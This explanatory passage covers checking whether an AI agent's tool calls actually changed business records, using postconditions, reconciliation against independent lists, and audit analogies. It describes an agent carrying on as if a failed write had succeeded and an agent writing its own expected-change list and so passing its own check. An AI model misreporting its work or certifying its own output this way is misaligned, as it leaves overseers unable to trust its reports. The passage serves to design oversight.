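A change can be missing from the database even when the log of the agent's steps is complete. Suppose the agent requested the fifth credit note, but the connection failed before the database saved it, and the agent carried on as if it had been saved. The log would contain five requests, but the database would contain only four notes. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) calls this a missing committed effect and distinguishes it from a step that the agent never planned. Comparing the list of returns with the database finds both kinds of omission.

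The agent often has no way to learn whether it changed a record. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Trofimov and Novikov show that MCP's standard labels can describe a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive, but can't show whether a particular change took effect.

One remedy is to check the database after a call. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, define a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action worked. For an invoice, it is

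C = [row exists] ∧ [invoice number is correct] ∧ [amount is correct]

where ∧ means "and". A check that only looked for the row would miss a blank amount. Someone who knows the business has to write each postcondition, because software can't work it out from the call alone.

In simulated customer and invoice tasks, this method greatly reduced duplicate actions but left the success rate about the same. It protects less well against omissions. The published algorithm checks the database only after an ambiguous reply, so a partial write that returned "success" would go unchecked. Even a stricter version would miss a credit note that the agent never requested, because no call would trigger the check. The company therefore also needs a comparison for the whole job.

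The comparison also has to wait until the data has settled. Some systems take a moment to show a new record, and a program that checks too soon will report it missing. Mansoor and colleagues' check can return "unknown" and try again.

### Who should write the list?

If the agent writes the list of expected changes, it can repeat its own mistake. For example, if it overlooks customer 764 while reading an email about the returns, it will list four credit notes, write four and pass the comparison. *Beyond Approved Actions* calls this "self-attestation".

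Suppose the agent and a clerk who writes the list each overlook one return in 50. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only one return in 2,500. If the agent writes the list and then works from it, the comparison catches none of these mistakes, and the rate stays at one in 50. If a second AI model writes the list from the same email, the rate would probably be between these two, because a confusing line could mislead both models.

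The list also needs a different source. If the email mentions only four returns, a careful clerk who works from it will list only four. The warehouse log is better because the person who wrote it had seen the goods. The PCAOB's guidance on evidence similarly rates a knowledgeable source outside the company above purely internal ones.

The software also has to verify where the list came from. In one test of EffectMatch, a list from an untrusted source matched the changes exactly. With the source check switched off, the system accepted the list in all 20 runs.

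A list can go out of date if a sixth return arrives during the job. EffectMatch ties each approval to one run and to the data as it stood, so a relevant change cancels the approval. Instead of writing a new list each time, the company can write a rule, such as "every logged return must have one credit note for the same amount". But if the rule covers every case, an ordinary program could write the credit notes, and the company wouldn't need an agent for that part.

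### When there is nothing to compare with

Suppose an employee promises a customer a refund by telephone and nobody writes it down. If the agent never enters the refund, no comparison can find the omission. Unless the customer complains, the company's records look the same as if nobody had made the promise. Motro's ideal database would contain the refund, but nobody has a copy to compare with.

Some sources only seem independent. ACCA's examples of weak audit work include relying on a comparison of sales with VAT (sales tax) returns. A company normally prepares those returns from its own sales records, so a sale missing from the records will also be missing from the VAT return. The same problem arises if one agent reads the customer's email, logs the returned goods and writes the credit note. If the agent overlooked an email, there would be no log entry and no credit note, although the email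 might still be in the inbox.

ACCA also mentions a client that kept no delivery notes or sales orders, and suggests working from the goods that left its stock. Sometimes there is no substitute for the missing documents. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from Australia's auditing standards board, discusses companies whose transactions leave no documents outside the computer system. Auditors may then be unable to get enough evidence from the transactions, and have to test the company's controls instead. A company could test an agent the same way by sending through 100 invented returns and counting the credit notes. If it counted 98, it would know roughly how often the agent leaves one out, but not which real customers were affected.

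Comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how many items are missing from both. Suppose the warehouse logged 40 returns, customer service logged 36, and 32 appear on both lists. Customer service therefore logged 80% of the returns the warehouse logged. If it also logged 80% of all returns, there were 36 ÷ 0.8 = 45. The two lists together contain 44 different returns, so about one is missing from both. The estimate depends on the two departments missing returns independently, and it can't identify the customer whose return is missing.
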